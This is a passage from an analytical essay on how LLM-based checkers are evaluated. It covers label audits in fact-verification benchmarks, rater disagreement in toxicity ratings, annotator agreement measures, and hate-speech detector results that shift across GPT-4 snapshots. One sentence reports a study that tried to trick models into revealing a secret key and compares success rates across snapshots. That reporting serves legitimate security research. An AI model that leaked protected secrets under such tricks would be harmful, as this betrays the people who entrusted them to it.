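Such an audit has a built-in bias, which is easiest to see with one model. Suppose people review only the items where the model contradicts the label, and always reach the right answer. They repair every label that was wrong where the model was right. They never see the items where both were wrong, which still count as agreement. The model's score after the audit is therefore

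*a* + *j*

This kind of audit rechecks only the items on which the model and the label disagree, so it cannot lower the model's score. Even if every recheck is correct, the audit overstates the model's accuracy by the share of items on which the model and the label make the same error.

Seo and colleagues reduced this problem by using four models and following up if any one of them disagreed. An error could still stay hidden if all four models repeated it, or if GPT-4o-mini rejected the explanation from a model that had labelled the item correctly. No person inspected 1,405 of the 1,749 items (80%). Seo and colleagues say preliminary experiments suggested few of these had bad labels, but give no figures. If 3% of those labels are wrong, ClearFacts contains another 42 errors. Reading a random 200 of the uninspected items would have taken each reader about 13 hours and given a usable estimate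 of the error rate.

The choice of models matters because checkers with similar scores can flag quite different items. Godbole and Jia compared GPT-4 Turbo with a version of MiniCheck whose average score was within about a point of GPT-4 Turbo's. On 5 of 14 datasets, the two models agreed on fewer than half of the statements that at least one of them labeled unsupported. An audit using one model would have sent people to a different set of labels than an audit using the other.

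Label errors may also explain some of what Godbole and Jia counted as mistakes. On the ExpertQA dataset, GPT-4 Turbo recognised only 53% of the statements labelled unsupported. In the sample that Seo and colleagues took from ExpertQA, at most 29 of the 50 "not attributable" labels were still considered correct after the audit. A perfect checker would therefore have matched at most 58% of those 50 original labels. The two samples differ, so the comparison is only suggestive.

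### A lenient standard

Most of the corrections in ClearFacts changed "not attributable" to "attributable". The "attributable" class grew from 876 items to 897, even though it also lost some items to GrayFacts, so at least 69 of the 117 corrections must have been in this direction. The "not attributable" class shrank from 873 to 693.

The instructions may be one reason. The prompt for the four selecting models counted a statement as supported if the document strongly implied it, and the annotators' definition of "attributable" also included implied information. Some of the original benchmarks may have had a stricter rule, in which case a "correction" replaced one standard with another. The general LLMs in the ranking used the same lenient prompt as the selecting models, whereas MiniCheck had learned its standard from its training data.

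Excluding the selecting models from the ranking was sensible, but it didn't remove this advantage. Related models remained, including o1 and three models based on Llama. That relationship alone doesn't explain the gains very well, since Qwen2.5 32B gained almost as much as o1 and is unrelated to any of the selecting models. Leniency explains the gains better, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the only ranked LLM known to be as strict as MiniCheck on the ambiguous items, gained less than any other LLM except the weak Llama 3.1 8B. The published figures aren't enough to tell how far MiniCheck would have fallen under a stricter standard.

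Selection also explains much of the strange pattern of scores on GrayFacts, where o1 scored 9.4 and the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B scored 13.5. An item could enter GrayFacts only if at least one of the selecting models had contradicted its label, so models that tend to give the same answers as the selecting models were bound to do badly. Seo and colleagues suggest instead that the scores are low because different benchmarks label ambiguous cases differently. o1 classified 136 of the 159 items as attributable, and it could score as low as 9.4 only if at most 39 of the 159 were labelled attributable. A program that always answered "not attributable" would therefore have scored at least 43, compared with 30.9 for the best checker.

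Disagreement between models is better evidence that these items are ambiguous, because measuring it doesn't involve the labels. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o1 agreed with each other on 85.3% of ClearFacts but only 69.2% of GrayFacts.

### The human step

The two annotators first agreed on only 52.4% of the 344 items. Some disagreement is to be expected when a pipeline is meant to find difficult cases, and Seo and colleagues took it as a sign of ambiguity. But annotators also disagree when one of them has overlooked something. A second round was supposed to separate ambiguous items from oversights, and the paper describes it inconsistently. According to the main text, the annotators reviewed 106 items of one type and 65 of another, whereas the appendix reports that they revised 65 annotations out of 106 cases. The division between "ambiguous" and "mislabelled" items is therefore less certain than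 the exact counts suggest.

The annotators also read the model's explanation before giving their own answer, and the instructions encouraged them to ask ChatGPT for help but warned them not to trust it fully. A fluent explanation could have persuaded both of them. Nahum and colleagues avoided this risk by hiding the original label and the model's verdict from their two experts. The experts' kappa was only 0.49 before they discussed their differences and 0.85 afterwards.

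Two careful people can also agree and be wrong. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), a benchmark with long documents, trained annotators were right about 77% of the time individually and 89% of the time when two agreed. If the 89% rate applied to the 117 corrections, about 13 would be wrong.

Even so, the original labels were probably unsound, since two people accepted each correction and many of the ambiguous examples are plainly ambiguous. It is unclear how many labels were wrong and how much of MiniCheck's fall reflects its own mistakes. *FaithLens* (2025), which introduced a newer fact verifier, used the cleaned data "for a fair comparison", so any bias in the audit also affects that verifier's scores.

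### Errors in the other direction

Other audits found many unsupported statements that the original annotators had missed. *FaithLens* and Seo and colleagues both drew on RAGTruth, a collection of LLM answers in which annotators marked the unsupported passages. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) compares RAGTruth's original labels with a refined version. The two differ in 1,546 cases, and in 676 of those the original annotators had marked nothing. The newly marked passages were often generalisations that went beyond the source (39%) or inferences stated as fact (18%). A lenient checker would probably accept many of these, and an audit that reviewed only the checker's objections would then miss them. In the 100 RAGTruth items that Seo and colleagues used, the number of "attributable" labels was 50 both before and after the audit.

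Researchers can look for such errors by asking a model to list as many possible errors as it can, then having people decide which are real. In *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025), doing this for a set of summaries raised the number of marked errors from 1,627 to 2,131.

Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, measured how often a person and a model miss the same error. They asked specialists with PhD-level training to verify claims from long AI-written research reports in their own fields, and hid 143 claims with known answers among them. The specialists got 60.8% of these right. Because 120 of the 143 claims contained planted errors, this low score mostly reflects how often the specialists overlooked them.

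The specialists then reviewed the cases where an AI agent disagreed with them, and they could see the agent's evidence. In what appears to be the first round, they adopted the agent's correct answer on 22.4% of the hidden claims, rejected its wrong answer on 13.3%, and were misled on 2.8%. On another 11.2%, the specialist and the agent were both wrong, and all of those errors went undetected. Two more rounds with stronger agents raised the accuracy of the labels to 90.9%. A better model can therefore expose errors that an earlier model shared with the labels, which is a good reason to repeat an audit.

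Huang and colleagues also used their own checker to audit older benchmarks. After they examined its disagreements with the labels, their estimate of its accuracy rose by about 10 points on SciFact, to 94.7%, and by 11 points on Factcheck-Bench, to 93.0%. Because they examined only disagreements, these estimates could not go down. They acknowledge that repeated revisions could fit a benchmark to the tendencies of the models used to challenge its labels, and they plan a new expert review whenever revisions have changed more than 5% of the labels.

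### Labels with a date and a list of sources

Seo and colleagues found only one ambiguous item among their 90 from SciFact, whereas Huang and colleagues disputed many of SciFact's labels. This is probably partly because Huang and colleagues' checker searched the web, while the checkers in Seo and colleagues' audit saw only the document provided. A claim that one paper doesn't support can still be well supported by the rest of the literature.

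Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, built a Japanese benchmark that makes such conditions explicit. Its 1,913 claims come from LLM answers to questions about misleading social media posts, such as whether calling an ambulance in Japan is free. Each label applies to a stated date because the answers to 46% of the questions can change over time. Evidence must come from a fixed list of 1,397 web domains. The benchmark also records whether each claim answers the question directly or only adds detail. All six LLMs tested were less accurate on the direct answers, which an overall score would have hidden.

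Three professional annotators judged every claim, so no model chose which claims people would read. But a claim was labelled "supported" even if only one annotator chose that label and the other two found too little information, which hides the kind of disagreement that Seo and colleagues treated as ambiguity. Two more annotators rechecked 50 claims, and all the labels agreed on 94% of them. However, these two annotators saw only the passage behind the original judgement, so they could not notice if a better source was missing.

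The work cost about $7.50 per claim. At that price, having three people judge all 1,749 items that Seo and colleagues pooled would have cost about $13,000.

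## Rating toxicity: when annotators reasonably disagree

Seo and colleagues could move their ambiguous fact-checking items into a separate set because those items were a minority. This is harder when the task is to find toxic comments. A remark such as "only a fool would vote for this" is rude, but reasonable people can disagree about whether it is toxic, and a toxicity benchmark is usually meant to measure how people react.

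Benchmark builders usually settle such disagreements by a vote. Several people label each comment, the majority answer becomes the reference label, and evaluators score a checker by how often it matches that label. If three of five people call a comment toxic, a checker that answers "not toxic" is marked wrong, even though two of the five gave the same answer.

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, argue that this procedure can lead evaluators to choose the wrong checker. They ran experiments with 11 rating tasks and nine commercial language models. In the worst case, the checker selected by the usual procedure performed 31% worse than the one selected by their own method, which allows more than one answer per item.

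### From what raters think to what they record

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the same paper, models how a rater's opinion becomes a recorded label. The model starts with the response set, which contains every answer the rater finds reasonable. A yes-or-no question about toxicity has three possible response sets: only "toxic", only "not toxic", or both. The symbol θ stands for the share of raters who hold each one.

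Raters also make random errors. Someone who misreads a comment may report a different response set from the one they would choose after careful thought. A matrix E holds the probabilities of these errors, so Eθ gives the shares of the response sets as reported, errors included.

Most benchmarks then ask for a single answer, which is known as forced choice. A rater who finds only one answer reasonable gives that answer, but a rater who finds both reasonable has to pick one. A second matrix, F, holds the probabilities of these picks. The recorded ratings, O, are therefore

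O = F(Eθ)

Suppose that 60% of raters find both "toxic" and "not toxic" reasonable for some comment, and 40% find only "not toxic" reasonable. Those who find both reasonable give the writer the benefit of the doubt and choose "toxic" only one time in ten. If nobody makes a mistake, the ratings come out as follows:

| Answers the rater finds reasonable | Share of raters | Chance of choosing "toxic" | Recorded as "toxic" |
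|---|---|---|---|
| Only "toxic" | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Only "not toxic" | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Both | 60% | 10% | 6% |

Under forced choice, 6% of the raters answer "toxic", although 60% would accept that label. Random error changes the figure much less in this example. If one in twenty of the raters who find only "not toxic" reasonable misreads the comment and answers "toxic", the share rises from 6% to 8%.

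Nobody could work out the 60% from the 6%, because the ratings would look the same if 6% of people found only "toxic" reasonable and the other 94% found only "not toxic" reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues prove more generally that, even without rater error, forced-choice ratings reveal the response sets only if the task is "fully specified", meaning that each possible response set has its own answer option. A yes-or-no question becomes fully specified if it gains a "maybe" option that raters must choose whenever they find both answers reasonable.

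The model assumes, as a simplification, that everyone who finds both answers reasonable for a given comment is equally likely to choose "toxic". In practice, a cautious rater might nearly always choose it and a permissive one almost never. But information is lost even without this assumption, because a single recorded answer can't show whether the rater would also have accepted the other one.

### How the best checker can change

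Imagine a benchmark of 100 comments. Everyone agrees that 60 are harmless and 20 are toxic, and the other 20 are like the comment in the example. Checker A passes all 20 disputed comments and makes five mistakes on the clear ones. Checker B flags all 20 disputed comments and makes two mistakes on the clear ones. Their scores depend on what counts as correct:

| What counts as correct | Checker A | Checker B |
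|---|---|---|
| Matching the majority of forced choices | 95 | 78 |
| Flagging a comment if at least half of people would accept "toxic" | 75 | 98 |
| Giving any answer that at least half of people would accept | 95 | 98 |

A scores far better against the majority-vote labels, but B is far better for a website that wants to hide comments that at least half of its readers could reasonably call toxic. B also makes fewer mistakes on the clear comments, but its majority-vote score doesn't show this because all 20 of its flags on disputed comments count as false alarms.

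Response sets do not determine which of these scores is right. Everyone in the example would accept "not toxic" for the disputed comments, so a website that removes only what nobody would defend should keep all 20. For that website, A would be the better choice. Guerdan and colleagues call the cut-off a policy decision. Knowing that 60% of people would accept a label helps with that decision, but a moderator cannot work out what to do about the comment from that percentage alone.

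The problem is worst when people and checkers break ties in opposite directions. A language model might identify both answers as reasonable, as most people do, and then choose "toxic" because its makers trained it to be careful. Scoring against the majority label of "not toxic" would count that choice as an error, but would count a model that missed the harsher reading as correct.

Guerdan and colleagues construct a similar case with two checkers. People in their example find both answers reasonable 10% of the time, and their recorded choices split 40% to 60%. One checker's choices split in exactly the same way, but it returns both answers 40% of the time when asked for every reasonable one. The other checker has the same response sets as people but breaks ties the other way, so its choices split 50% to 50%. A comparison of single answers favours the checker with the wrong response sets,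 and a comparison of response sets favours the one that matches people. (The example gives one figure for the first checker as 0.6 where its own matrices imply 1.0, but the correct figure only widens the gap.)

They also prove that unless one score always rises whenever another does, the two scores will rank some pair of checkers in opposite orders on some set of ratings. The proof puts all the weight on a single item, so it shows that reversals are possible, but not that they are common.

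Guerdan and colleagues simulated 50 checkers rating 100 items to see how often the choice of score matters. When people and checkers broke ties in the same direction, choosing by any of the tested scores yielded similarly good checkers. But when they broke ties in different directions, scores based on majority labels were only weakly related to how well a checker filtered comments.

Random rater error had less effect on the choice of checker, partly because of the design. The errors affected only the people, and the simulated checkers differed from people at random, so wrong labels lowered all the checkers' scores about equally. Reference errors in fact verification cancel out under the same condition. A real checker may share people's mistakes, which could change the ranking.

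### What the experiments had to assume

The simulation could specify what people found reasonable, but real datasets seldom record it. In Civil Comments, a collection of online comments with toxicity ratings, raters could answer "hard to say", which would have been useful evidence of doubt. However, the published data combine that answer with "not toxic", so researchers cannot separate the two.

Guerdan and colleagues therefore asked the language models two questions about each item, one for the best answer and one for all reasonable answers, but they had to assume the second answer for people. They used a parameter, β, for the probability that someone who gave the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one. In the worked example, 54% of raters chose "not toxic" but would have accepted "toxic", out of 94% who chose "not toxic", so β is 0.54 / 0.94 = 0.57. If a share *p* of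 raters chose "toxic", the share who would accept it is

*p* + β(1 − *p*)

If 30% of raters called a comment toxic, 30% of people would accept that label when β is assumed to be 0, and 58% would when β is assumed to be 0.4. With a cut-off of 50%, the comment counts as toxic only under the second assumption.

A small experiment on Civil Comments in the earlier version of the paper shows how much this can matter. Its five models are now old, and the larger experiment has replaced its main figures, but it reports results for several values of β. For two of the models, the table gives the share of comments on which the model's decision matched the one implied by people's ratings, with a cut-off of 50%.

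| Assumed β | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61% | 6% |
| 0.1 | 66% | 26% |
| 0.2 | 68% | 52% |
| 0.3 | 55% | 84% |
| 0.4 | 42% | 100% |

Claude was the best of the five models when β was 0.2 or less, and Mistral Small was the best when β was 0.3 or more. Neither result is strong evidence that the winning model judges toxicity well. At β = 0, reversing every Mistral Small decision would have matched people's judgments on 94% of comments, far more than Claude matched. The most likely explanation is that Mistral Small called nearly every comment toxic and that a higher β made nearly every comment count as toxic.

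The models' answers suggest that researchers cannot safely assume a single value for β. Guerdan and colleagues estimated β for each model by comparing the model's answers to the two questions, and the values differed between models on the same task and between tasks for the same model. People probably vary too. The case against majority labels requires only that some people would accept an answer they did not choose. The size of the loss, however, depends on the value of β, so the 31% is much less certain than the direction of the effect.

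The larger experiment also covered natural language inference (whether one sentence follows from another), the quality and accuracy of summaries, and replies in conversations, so the problem is not limited to toxicity. For Civil Comments, however, Guerdan and colleagues deliberately chose comments that divided raters. The choice of score would probably matter less on an ordinary sample with many plainly harmless comments.

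### Collecting more answers and keeping them

The most direct remedy is to ask raters for every answer they find reasonable. In a yes-or-no task, a "maybe" option with a strict rule for its use collects the same information. In the simulations, one rating per item on a fully specified task led to choices as good as those from three ratings per item on an ordinary forced-choice task.

Evaluators can then compare the share of people who would accept each label with the checker's share, which they estimate by running the checker several times. Guerdan and colleagues recommend the mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between these shares. It performed well in most of their experiments, but in the small Civil Comments experiment it selected Mistral Small at β = 0, when that model's decisions matched people's on only 6% of comments. The squared error can be small even when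 every decision is wrong. If 45% of people would accept "toxic" and the checker accepts it 55% of the time, the shares are close but fall on opposite sides of a 50% cut-off. Evaluators who intend to filter comments should therefore also check how often the checker's decisions match people's.

A second remedy is to keep the distribution of ratings instead of reducing it to a majority label. This distinguishes a comment that 51% of raters call toxic from one that 99% call toxic. It is useful when the only available ratings are forced choices, but it can't recover the information that forced choice discards. In the worked example, the distribution is 6% "toxic" and 94% "not toxic", and the 60% can't be inferred from it.

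The result also depends on how evaluators compare the distributions. One common measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, changes value when the two distributions are swapped. In the small experiment at β = 0, it selected Claude in one direction and Mistral Small in the other.

The main drawback of both remedies is that they need several ratings per item. If 60% of people would accept "toxic" and five raters report every label they find reasonable, there is a 32% chance that fewer than half will include "toxic". With 25 raters, the chance falls to 15%. Guerdan and colleagues found that with a single forced-choice rating per item, the decision differed from that of the whole simulated population on 30% of items.

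More answer options make the problem worse. A five-point scale has 31 possible response sets, but one dataset of rated summaries has only eight ratings per item. Its scale was reduced to two values to get stable estimates, which also discarded the difference between a 4 and a 5.

The extra work for raters depends on the task. Marking both answers to a yes-or-no question may be easier than struggling to choose one, but considering each of ten options separately takes longer. Asking the checker for all reasonable answers takes no more calls than asking for one, but asking both questions doubles the number.

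Asking both questions for only a small sample is a compromise that takes less work. Guerdan and colleagues tried this with 200 pairs of answers, used them to estimate how forced choices relate to response sets, and applied the result to the remaining ratings. It worked well in their tests, but the annotators' response sets were simulated. Collecting 200 real pairs would take modest effort and would replace the paper's most important assumption with a measurement.

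Response sets, unlike forced choice, also let a tired or timid rater mark both answers every time, which would look like widespread ambiguity. Asking for a short reason whenever someone marks both would discourage this, but would mean more work.

### Seeking consensus instead

Many researchers instead try to remove disagreement. They write a guide, have raters label a trial batch independently, and measure how well the raters agree. The raters discuss the items they labeled differently, the researchers clarify the guide, and the process repeats until agreement is high enough. Someone more experienced may settle the remaining disagreements.

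A common measure for this purpose is Krippendorff's alpha, named after the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

*D*ₒ is the observed disagreement between raters, and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected if the same ratings were assigned to items at random. Researchers interpret alpha's values as they do those of Cohen's kappa, but alpha can also handle more than two raters, missing ratings, and scales on which some disagreements are larger than others. When two raters each label every item, alpha and kappa are often almost identical.

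Krippendorff advised researchers to rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.8, to draw only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.8, and to discard anything lower. These thresholds are conventions, and the right one depends on how much harm a wrong conclusion would do.

Alpha can be high even when some items have no single right answer. In the imaginary benchmark of 100 comments, two raters always agree on the 80 clear comments and disagree on each disputed one with a probability of only 11%, because nearly all undecided raters choose "not toxic". Observed disagreement is 0.023, expected disagreement is 0.334, and alpha is 0.93. The benchmark passes the 0.8 threshold, even though most raters would accept either answer for a fifth of its comments. If raters with the same opinions had broken ties by tossing a coin, alpha would have been 0.78.

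A low alpha does not prove that raters were careless, although sometimes they were. The two experts in Nahum and colleagues' audit agreed far more after discussing their differences, so many of their initial disagreements must have involved something one of them had missed or a question that a shared rule could settle. Treating all such disagreements as legitimate differences of opinion would preserve mistakes in the reference labels.

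Discussion can help raters tell an oversight from a real difference of opinion. If one rater points to a sentence and the other says "I missed that", the item had a right answer. If both still hold their views after seeing the same evidence, a forced consensus reflects the view of the more senior or more stubborn rater. Agreement after discussion is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement before it.

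Consensus suits tasks with a factual answer, such as whether a program writes past the end of a buffer, and tasks where somebody has the authority to make a rule, such as how much rounding a fact-checking benchmark allows. Response sets or full distributions suit tasks that measure people's reactions, such as whether an answer is helpful or a joke is offensive. Training raters to agree on those tasks would remove some of what the researchers wanted to measure.

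Toxicity can belong in either group. A website that enforces a written policy can train moderators to apply it, and their agreement is then useful evidence. If the policy bans any insult aimed at a named person, for example, moderators can become very consistent about this, and the benchmark will measure whether a checker follows the policy. Researchers who use the same labels to measure whether readers find the comments toxic will have a construct validity problem, however high the alpha.

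### Two authors and a kappa of 0.79

*MCeT* (Ahmed, Song and colleagues, 2025) took the consensus approach to a task that leaves less room for reasonable disagreement than rating toxicity. MCeT checks sequence diagrams, which show how the parts of a system exchange messages. It compares a diagram with the written requirements and lists the faults it finds, such as a message that goes to the database when it is required to go to the user.

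The simplest way to check a diagram against its requirements is to give a language model the whole diagram and all the requirements at once. MCeT also checks each message and each requirement separately. It then discards complaints that conflict with a requirement it has already judged correctly implemented. Ahmed and colleagues ran it with GPT-4o-mini on 76 diagrams that GPT-3.5 had drawn from industrial requirements.

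No complete list of the real faults existed, so two of the paper's authors, software engineers with four and six years of experience, judged the complaints. They independently answered "yes" or "no" for every complaint about the first 20% of the diagrams, and their agreement had a Cohen's kappa of 0.79. They then settled their disagreements, agreed on how to treat similar cases, and divided the remaining complaints between them, so only one of them judged each.

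By these judgments, 938 of MCeT's 1,155 complaints were correct, a precision of 0.81. The simple method's precision was 0.58, with 78 of 134 complaints correct.

The kappa supports an important part of this procedure, that the two authors were fairly interchangeable. MCeT had produced 261 complaints about the first 16 diagrams, and the authors eventually accepted 73% of them. If each had accepted about that share at first, a kappa of 0.79 means that they agreed on roughly 92% of the complaints and disagreed on about 22. At that rate, having the other author judge every complaint could move MCeT's precision by at most about eight points, so it would stay between 0.73 and 0.89. The actual change would be smaller because some of the changed judgments would cancel out. The same shift could raise the simple method's precision only to about 0.66, so MCeT would stay ahead.

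This calculation assumes that the authors agreed as well on the later diagrams as on the early ones. Their overlapping batch was the first fifth in the benchmark's order instead of a random fifth, and neighbouring diagrams often come from variants of the same requirements. Their discussion should have improved agreement afterwards, but they could have checked this with a second overlapping batch near the end.

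The two common scales also rate the result differently. Ahmed and colleagues call 0.79 "substantial" and close to almost perfect, but on Krippendorff's scale it would fall just short of the level required for firm conclusions.

Both raters helped create the tool and may have shared a broad definition of a fault, which would raise the precision without lowering their kappa. A broad definition would also help the simple method, so the comparison between the two methods is more reliable than the precision of 0.81 itself. About 268 of the 938 accepted complaints would have to be wrong to bring MCeT's precision down to 0.58.

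A list of faults compiled by other people is a better check on shared generosity. The researchers who built the benchmark had recorded 135 faults in the diagrams, and MCeT found 88 of them (65%), compared with 46 (34%) for the simple method. Ahmed and colleagues still had to decide which complaints matched which recorded faults, but this is good evidence that MCeT finds more real problems than the simple method.

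The evidence is weaker for the 391 accepted complaints that matched none of the recorded faults. Ahmed and colleagues count these as real faults that the benchmark's builders missed or did not report. But the builders may have seen some of them and not considered them faults. Engineers who had no part in either project could judge a random sample of 100 of these complaints in a reasonable time.

Some complaints may have no single right answer, even for outside engineers. Under one set of requirements, an autopilot should engage only when the pilot selects it, and a separate sentence states that it should engage when the pilot selects the "engage switch". The diagram shows this action once. MCeT reported that the diagram left out one of the requirements, and Ahmed and colleagues counted this complaint as a false alarm caused by vague wording. An engineer who thought the two sentences described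 different actions could reasonably have accepted it. A rating option of "depends on how you read the requirement" would have let the two authors separate cases like this from MCeT's clear mistakes.

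## Detecting hate speech with GPT-4: results that change with the model version

Hate speech raises the same difficulty as toxicity, since reasonable people disagree about where an insult becomes hate. Two language models can draw that line in different places while following the same instructions. Evertz and colleagues, who also ran the leakage experiment on vulnerability detectors, tested a published hate speech detector on three OpenAI models with "GPT-4" in their names. The detector's builders had named its model only as GPT-4. The detector caught 82% of the hateful tweets with one model and 41% with another.

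*Moderating New Waves of Online Hate with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Vishwamitra and colleagues, 2023) introduced the detector, which is designed for sudden waves of abuse, such as those early in the COVID-19 pandemic, that use insults too new for older filters. A program picks out new targets and insults from a few example tweets and adds them to a prompt. Following the prompt, the model answers in turn whether the tweet mentions a group or a person, whether it contains derogatory terms, and whether those terms are aimed at the target and incite hate, and then gives a verdict. Vishwamitra and colleagues reported an overall accuracy of 94% or 95% in every quarter they tested.

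### Three models, three results

Evertz and colleagues rebuilt the detector with the original prompt template and the original labelled tweets. The tweets were about COVID-19 vaccines, the 2021 attack on the US Capitol and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. For each topic, they collected new terms from the first quarter of the year and tested the detector on tweets from the second.

The reported percentages are consistent with a test set of 416 tweets, 156 of them labelled hateful. The original paper's second-quarter sets for these topics also total 416 tweets, so the counts in the last two columns are almost certainly right.

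| Model | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Hateful tweets caught (of 156) | False alarms (of 260) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4-0613 (June 2023) | 88.7% | 87.1% | 82.1% | 128 | 19 |
| gpt-4-0125-preview (January 2024) | 77.2% | 95.5% | 41.0% | 64 | 3 |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 (April 2025) | 82.5% | 88.1% | 61.5% | 96 | 13 |

The January 2024 model catches half as many hateful tweets as the June 2023 model, but its accuracy is only moderately lower. A program that flagged nothing would be 62.5% accurate. Accuracy also counts misses and false alarms equally. The January 2024 model made 92 misses and 3 false alarms. A detector with 3 misses and 92 false alarms would have the same accuracy, but it would send moderators many harmless posts, whereas the January 2024 model would leave most of the hateful tweets online.

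### A different threshold for hate

Evertz and colleagues read the models' answers and found that the two newer models had a higher threshold for hate. In their example, which the dataset labels hateful, a tweet dares an unvaccinated person to "say it to my face" and adds a string of insults. The June 2023 model gave it the same label because it interpreted the insults as an attack on anti-vaxxers as a group. GPT-4.1's answer also mentioned the insults but classified the tweet as toxic rather than hateful because it did not incite violence or hatred.

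Neither answer is plainly wrong. The definition that Vishwamitra and colleagues quote covers "hatred, hostility, or violence" towards a group, and the tweet is hostile. But their prompt also includes a question about incitement, and GPT-4.1 may have given that question more weight. Some of the lost recall could therefore come from a different reading of the definition rather than a failure to understand the tweets.

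A higher threshold normally causes more misses and fewer false alarms. The January 2024 model fits this pattern, with 64 more misses and 16 fewer false alarms than the June 2023 model. GPT-4.1 missed 32 more hateful tweets but raised only 6 fewer false alarms, so besides being more cautious, it may be worse at telling the two classes apart, at least as this dataset labels them. One set of yes-or-no verdicts per model isn't enough to tell, and Evertz and colleagues do not count how many of the disagreements follow the pattern in their example.

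The experiment is weaker evidence about change within a single product, because GPT-4.1 is a separate product from GPT-4. Evertz and colleagues also list the January 2024 model under GPT-4 Turbo elsewhere in the paper. A reader who knows only that a detector uses "GPT-4" could still easily pick the wrong model.

They also used the same prompt for every model, though they think more tailored prompts could probably adjust the threshold. Their results therefore show what happens when someone replaces the model and changes nothing else, as a company might when its old model is withdrawn. To find out how well the method can work on each model, a researcher would need to adjust the prompt using the first-quarter tweets and test it on the second-quarter tweets.

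Evertz and colleagues ran the models at a temperature of 1.0, which lets answers vary between runs, and reported one result per model. Chance is very unlikely to have halved the recall, but it could explain the one-point difference in precision between GPT-4.1 and the June 2023 model.

### Whether the original finding survives

Of the three models, only gpt-4-0613 existed when Vishwamitra and colleagues published their paper, so it is the closest match to what they used. Their accuracy on these three sets averages about 95%, six points higher than Evertz and colleagues obtained with gpt-4-0613. The rebuilt detector differs from the original in some details, including its use of the newer GPT-4.1 mini to sort the new terms, so something other than the main model may have caused the gap.

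The original paper's main finding was that the detector beat two smaller language models trained on hate-speech data. On the same three sets, the published accuracy of each smaller model averages about 81%. The rebuilt detector is clearly ahead with the June 2023 model (88.7%), about level with GPT-4.1 (82.5%), and behind with the January 2024 model (77.2%). This comparison is rough because Evertz and colleagues did not rerun the smaller models. Still, whether the finding holds could depend on the choice of model, and a user who knows only that the detector uses "GPT-4" cannot tell which result to expect.

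### Four claims that one result might support

This case illustrates two faults that Evertz and colleagues distinguish. Model ambiguity means that a paper gives too little detail to identify the model it used. The surrogate fallacy means applying a finding from one model to others without testing them. Reporting the full version name fixes the ambiguity, but it doesn't show that another model would behave the same way.

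Readers might take a result from one model as support for any of four claims, each of which needs different evidence. A snapshot is one dated version of a model sold under a more general name.

| Claim about | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| This snapshot | gpt-4-0613 catches 82% of these hateful tweets | Exact version, prompt, settings and date; repeated runs |
| This model name over time | "GPT-4" will still catch about 82% next year | The same tweets, rerun at intervals under that name |
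| Other models | Claude and Gemini would do about as well | Results from those models |
| The method, whatever the model | Asking step-by-step questions beats a simpler prompt | Both prompts on several dissimilar models, with similar effort spent on adjusting each |

Vishwamitra and colleagues compared their step-by-step questions with a simpler prompt, and the questions raised accuracy by 7 to 12 points, depending on the topic. This is good evidence for the method on GPT-4. They say they designed the prompts to be compatible with various LLMs, but they tested them only on that model.

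### The same name over time

Some providers make it hard to identify a snapshot. According to *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (2026), OpenAI offered dated snapshots in spring 2026, while Anthropic and Google did not. The paper therefore treats its results for undated models as valid only for the days they were collected.

*Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) reports a probable unannounced change to a chatbot. Claude Sonnet 5 rated political actions and reforms every day through the chat interface, and was also asked when its knowledge ended. It answered January 2026 on 23 days and August 2026 on six. On those six days, its comments were about 16% longer and its average score for the reforms was 3.41 instead of 3.67. A model's statements about itself are unreliable, but the simultaneous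 change in answers, style and ratings suggests that users were getting a different model or configuration.

Evertz and colleagues also compared true snapshots of the same product, but on a different task. They gave each model a secret key and tried to trick it into revealing the key. The attacks succeeded 4.6% of the time on one snapshot of GPT-3.5 Turbo and 16.1% on the next, but 9.6% and 8.1% on two snapshots of GPT-4. Snapshots with the same model name can therefore behave very differently or almost the same, and researchers can find out which only by testing them.

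Repeating a small test is an easy way to notice such changes. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of automatic essay scoring, had every model score the same 12 essays at the start of data collection, once during it and at the end. The check was meant to reveal unannounced changes in behaviour, but it revealed that the provider had cut off access to Claude Sonnet 4 partway through the study.

Repeating a test can show that a model's behavior changed, but it often doesn't show why. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found undocumented changes in how a model moderated the same category of content. Its researchers could not tell whether the cause was a new policy, some other update or random variation.

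### Withdrawn models, missing files and changed behaviour

Rerunning a published study is harder than rerunning one's own. In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance*, Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) examined papers from two 2024 software engineering conferences and found 18 studies that used OpenAI models and supplied what looked like complete code and data. They could run only five of the 18 and could not fully reproduce any of them.

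They repeated the experiments up to 30 times and checked whether each published figure fell within the range containing 95% of their own results. Two of the five studies were partly reproducible by this standard, and the other three were not. The obstacles they met have quite different implications for the original findings.

The most common obstacles were missing files and unspecified versions of supporting software. Six of the 18 studies had incomplete materials. These gaps have little to do with language models. They prevent others from checking a published result, but they are not evidence that it was wrong.

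Withdrawn models affected at least four of the studies, and this was the only obstacle specific to commercial LLMs. If the provider has switched off a model, an exact rerun is impossible even with perfect code, so nobody can retest the original claim about that snapshot, though it may be true.

Changed behaviour is the most worrying cause for anyone who wants to use a result today, but it is the hardest to establish. Pan and colleagues reported that GPT-4 correctly translated 79.9% of a set of Python programs into other languages. Angermeir and colleagues never got more than 56%. Pan and colleagues had not named their version of GPT-4, so a difference between versions is a plausible explanation. However, Angermeir and colleagues also had to assemble the software that ran the translated programs, and a fault in that software could have lowered the score.

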